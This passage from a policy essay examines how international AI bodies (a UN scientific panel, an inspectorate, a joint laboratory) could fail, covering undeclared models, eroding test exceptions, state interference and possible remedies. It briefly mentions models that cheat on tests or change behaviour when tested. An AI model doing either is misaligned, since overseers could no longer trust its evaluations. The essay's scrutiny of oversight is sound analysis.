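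The UN Panel is less narrow than this. Most of its 40 members are AI experts, but they also include the journalist Maria Ressa and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. Four members work mainly for big American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the Panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outlet's investigation, and a tie to a donor does not show that anyone changed a finding. The Assembly requires members to disclose such conflicts, but disclosure only helps if someone decides who should stay out of which discussion.

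### The likely failures, ranked

| | Most likely | Next | Less likely | Confidence in the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Scientific panel** | Value judgements presented as science | Dissent lost in selection or drafting | Favouring risks that researchers can easily measure | Moderate |
| **Inspectorate** | Checking only declared models | Tests that become the goal | Exceptions that become normal | Moderate |
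| **Joint laboratory** | Exceptions that become normal | Dissenters filtered out in hiring | Risk thresholds presented as pure science | Low |

**A scientific panel** would be most tempted to present political choices as technical ones, because governments listen to it only while they believe it is neutral. Suppose it writes that a model becomes "high-risk" once it helps 5 novices in 100 through the dangerous procedure, and 30 governments copy the figure into law. A country with few hospitals might have preferred a limit of 1 in 100, and a country hoping for cheap medical advice might have accepted 10. Neither would have had a chance to argue for its preferred limit, because the panel presented the figure as a scientific finding. The panel's members could do this without intending to, like the aid experts Ferguson studied in Lesotho.

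The UN Panel has not set any such threshold. But its first report, written under a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", assumes that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between companies and governments. The suggestion is mild and may be sensible, but it is a view about who should have influence, which no experiment could establish.

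Dissent could also disappear during drafting. The Panel's members affirm broad agreement with its report but don't have to endorse every point, so readers can't tell who disagreed about what. The short schedule adds to the problem. UN climate scientists take six or seven years over each assessment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, while the AI Panel reports every year and can publish shorter briefs with less scrutiny. A member who doubts a paragraph a week before the deadline will probably settle for adding the word "may" and drop the objection.

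**An inspectorate** would probably begin by checking what its members had declared, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. Suppose a company declares the model it sells, and inspectors test it for a month and find little wrong. The company's engineers are also working with a stronger model, which it never declared because it isn't for sale. The inspectors' report is accurate but leaves out the company's most dangerous system. Inspectors would easily get into the habit of checking only what is declared because, as the Panel observed, government experts already depend mainly on the test data that developers choose to share.

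Inspectors could check whether a company's declarations are complete by comparing the computer chips it bought with the work it declared, and asking about any difference. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, and at several steps of their production a single company has 80 percent or more of the world market. Inspectors would most need the consent of the United States, which has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China, which has 15 percent. If both refused, inspectors would have no access to about 90 percent of that computing power.

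An international AI body could also start treating good test results as its goal, in place of safety. Suppose its members agree that a model may go on sale if it refuses 95 percent of a standard list of dangerous requests. Companies train their models on similar lists, the pass rate rises, and the inspectorate reports the rise as an improvement in safety. But nobody has checked whether a model that refuses to describe a poison will order the ingredients when working as an agent with a browser and a credit card.

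*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of national institutes, warns that automated grading may favour what a machine can easily score over what the tester wants to know. It advises testers to compare automated grades with human judgements. The guidance mainly covers automated tests of what models can do, and leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. That is a reasonable place to start, since new testers will probably run automated tests first, and the network may cover the rest later. The narrow scope would become a failure if governments made these tests a legal requirement and companies stopped paying for the others. After the network's meeting in San Diego, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that members had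 not settled on best practice for testing whole AI systems, as opposed to models.

**A joint laboratory** would be developing a dangerous and costly product for impatient governments. That makes NASA a closer precedent than CERN, whose members do not compete to own what it studies. Each time the laboratory's managers wanted to train a larger model before finishing its safety tests, they could cite the last time they had done so without harm.

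Hiring at a body that builds AI models would gradually filter out the people most likely to object. A researcher who thinks nobody should build the next model is unlikely to apply for a job building it. One who applies anyway and admits this view at the interview will seem uncommitted, and the panel may sincerely prefer someone more enthusiastic. After ten years, everyone on the staff would agree that careful people can train such models safely, partly because those who disagreed had never joined. An inspectorate could develop the opposite bias if it attracted mostly people who already thought AI was dangerous.

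The inspectorate's ranking is better supported than the laboratory's because it draws on an international organization that did similar work. No group of states has jointly built a technology as commercially valuable as frontier AI, so the laboratory could fail in a way that is not in the table.

### A 30-day rule after eight exceptions

Suppose a joint laboratory tests every new model for 30 days before anyone outside the test team may use it. The first time a member state has an urgent need, managers shorten the test by 15 percent, to 25.5 days, and nothing bad happens. The next time, they cut 15 percent from the 25.5 days.

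| Exceptions so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Days of testing** | 30 | 25.5 | 21.7 | 18.4 | 15.7 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 8.2 |

After eight exceptions, each cutting the remaining time by 15%, the 30-day test lasts 30 × 0.85^8, or about 8 days. The laboratory has lost almost three quarters of its testing time, although the largest single cut was four and a half days and the last was less than a day and a half. A manager who had asked for an 8-day test at the start would probably have met strong opposition.

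The damage occurred because managers did not measure every exception against the original rule. If they had, the eighth test would have lasted 25.5 days, like the first.

Better software might let testers do in 8 days what once took 30, in which case the laboratory should change the rule. It could find out whether 8 days is enough by recording the day on which testers discover each serious fault. If they had found 40 serious faults in earlier models, 12 of them after the eighth day, an 8-day test would have missed 30 percent. The laboratory would have to keep running some full-length tests, because testers can't learn from 8-day tests how many faults they would have found later.

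### Faster feedback than older bodies had

AI bodies may learn of their mistakes much sooner than the organizations in the earlier cases did. Nuclear inspectors visited Iraq's research centre twice a year, but a tester can ask an AI model thousands of questions in an afternoon and repeat them after every update. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Other countries' institutes and independent testers use the institute's free testing software, so they can check one another's results. When one company finds that its model cheats on a test, its rivals can also look for the same fault in their own.

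This is a strong reason not to assume that an AI inspectorate would repeat the history of the nuclear one, but it applies best to frequent faults. A thousand tests will probably reveal a fault that occurs once in a hundred uses, but not one that occurs once in a million or only when the model has something to gain. Rivals can also miss the same problem, as most of the world's economists did before 2008.

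Outside testing is also not fully independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on outside testers the companies choose. Government institutes are a partial exception, but the British one has no legal power to require a company to provide a model.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) raises a deeper doubt that even complete access to a model's inner workings may not show what it would do elsewhere if it changes its behaviour during tests. By contrast, when a company keeps a simple program secret, a court can force it to disclose the program and an expert can read it. Rost compared six arrangements and was the only person to rate them. The arrangements for the most capable AI were also among the newest and weakest, so the comparison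 can't show how much of the trouble comes from the models themselves.

### Is control by states the larger danger?

Governments have already interfered with existing AI bodies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on press reports, write that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. The interruption came from the White House's request rather than the habits of the institute's staff, so changing the institute's culture would not have prevented it.

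Governments also created the UN Panel's largest blind spot by barring it from considering military AI. They disagreed about how independent it should be. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The United States then complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members. Its delegate said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, the Inquirer reported. At its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel continues.

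The bodies that exist now are more at risk from control by states than from bad habits of their own, because they have little money, no power to compel anyone and hardly any history in which such habits could have formed. An inspectorate that followed the nuclear precedent would face both dangers in turn. Governments would first limit where inspectors could look, and the inspectors might later forget that anyone had wanted wider access.

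A joint laboratory is harder to judge. If it worked, its members would own something that each might want to use against rivals or its own citizens. That could happen if only two or three governments controlled the laboratory, though strict control by many could prevent it. Hatz describes how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. States left out of a laboratory's leadership would similarly suspect, perhaps correctly, that it served to preserve the dominance of the states in charge.

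### Remedies that older bodies have tried

None of the usual remedies has a record at an AI body, but older organizations have tried versions of each.

The best evidence supports using *evaluators who report to members*. The organizations that did well in Lall's ratings tended to have stronger systems of this kind. This doesn't prove that evaluators improve organizations, because well-run ones may be more willing to accept evaluators. Still, the bluntest accounts of failure at the IMF and the World Bank came from people whose job was to find it, though they mostly wrote after the damage was done. Evaluators at an AI inspectorate would be more useful if they examined a sample of its clearances every year, including those that had caused no trouble. They should also publish their findings, because member states sometimes prefer not to know, as when some blocked money for the UN's human rights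 initiative.

*Exceptions that expire* would stop each exception from shortening the 30-day rule further, since every new request would start again from 30 days. Expiry alone is weak protection because exceptions can be renewed repeatedly. One NASA manager waived the O-ring launch constraint six times in a row, and the World Bank kept extending its deadlines at the Sardar Sarovar dam until outsiders reviewed the project. An exception should lapse unless somebody who gains nothing from it agrees to renew it.

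*Mixed professions* have a more doubtful record. The IMF employed financial specialists before 2008, but many of its country economists seldom read their work. Putting a few lawyers and sociologists in a side office at an AI body would probably achieve as little. They would need the authority to stop something, such as a clearance. An inspectorate's most useful recruits might be customs officers, accountants and fraud investigators, who know how people hide things.

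*Protected dissent*, which is meant to counter a culture of conformity, has the weakest record of the four. The UN's promise to support staff who showed moral courage did not stop its officials in Myanmar from restraining their more outspoken colleagues. In several of the worst cases, staff had objected clearly and in writing. UNHCR's officers in Bangladesh and the UN's commander in Rwanda were already willing to disagree, but they needed their warnings to reach someone other than the superiors who had decided against them.

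An AI body could give its staff such a route, for example by letting any three testers send a warning directly to the member states. Some warnings would be wrong, and governments might leak them or use them against a rival's companies, so the testers would have to leave out technical secrets. Members would also have to decide beforehand who must respond, and how quickly. Germany has not yet settled this for the national institute it decided to create in June 2026. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) considers the decision about what happens after researchers find a serious risk far more consequential than the choice of host city.
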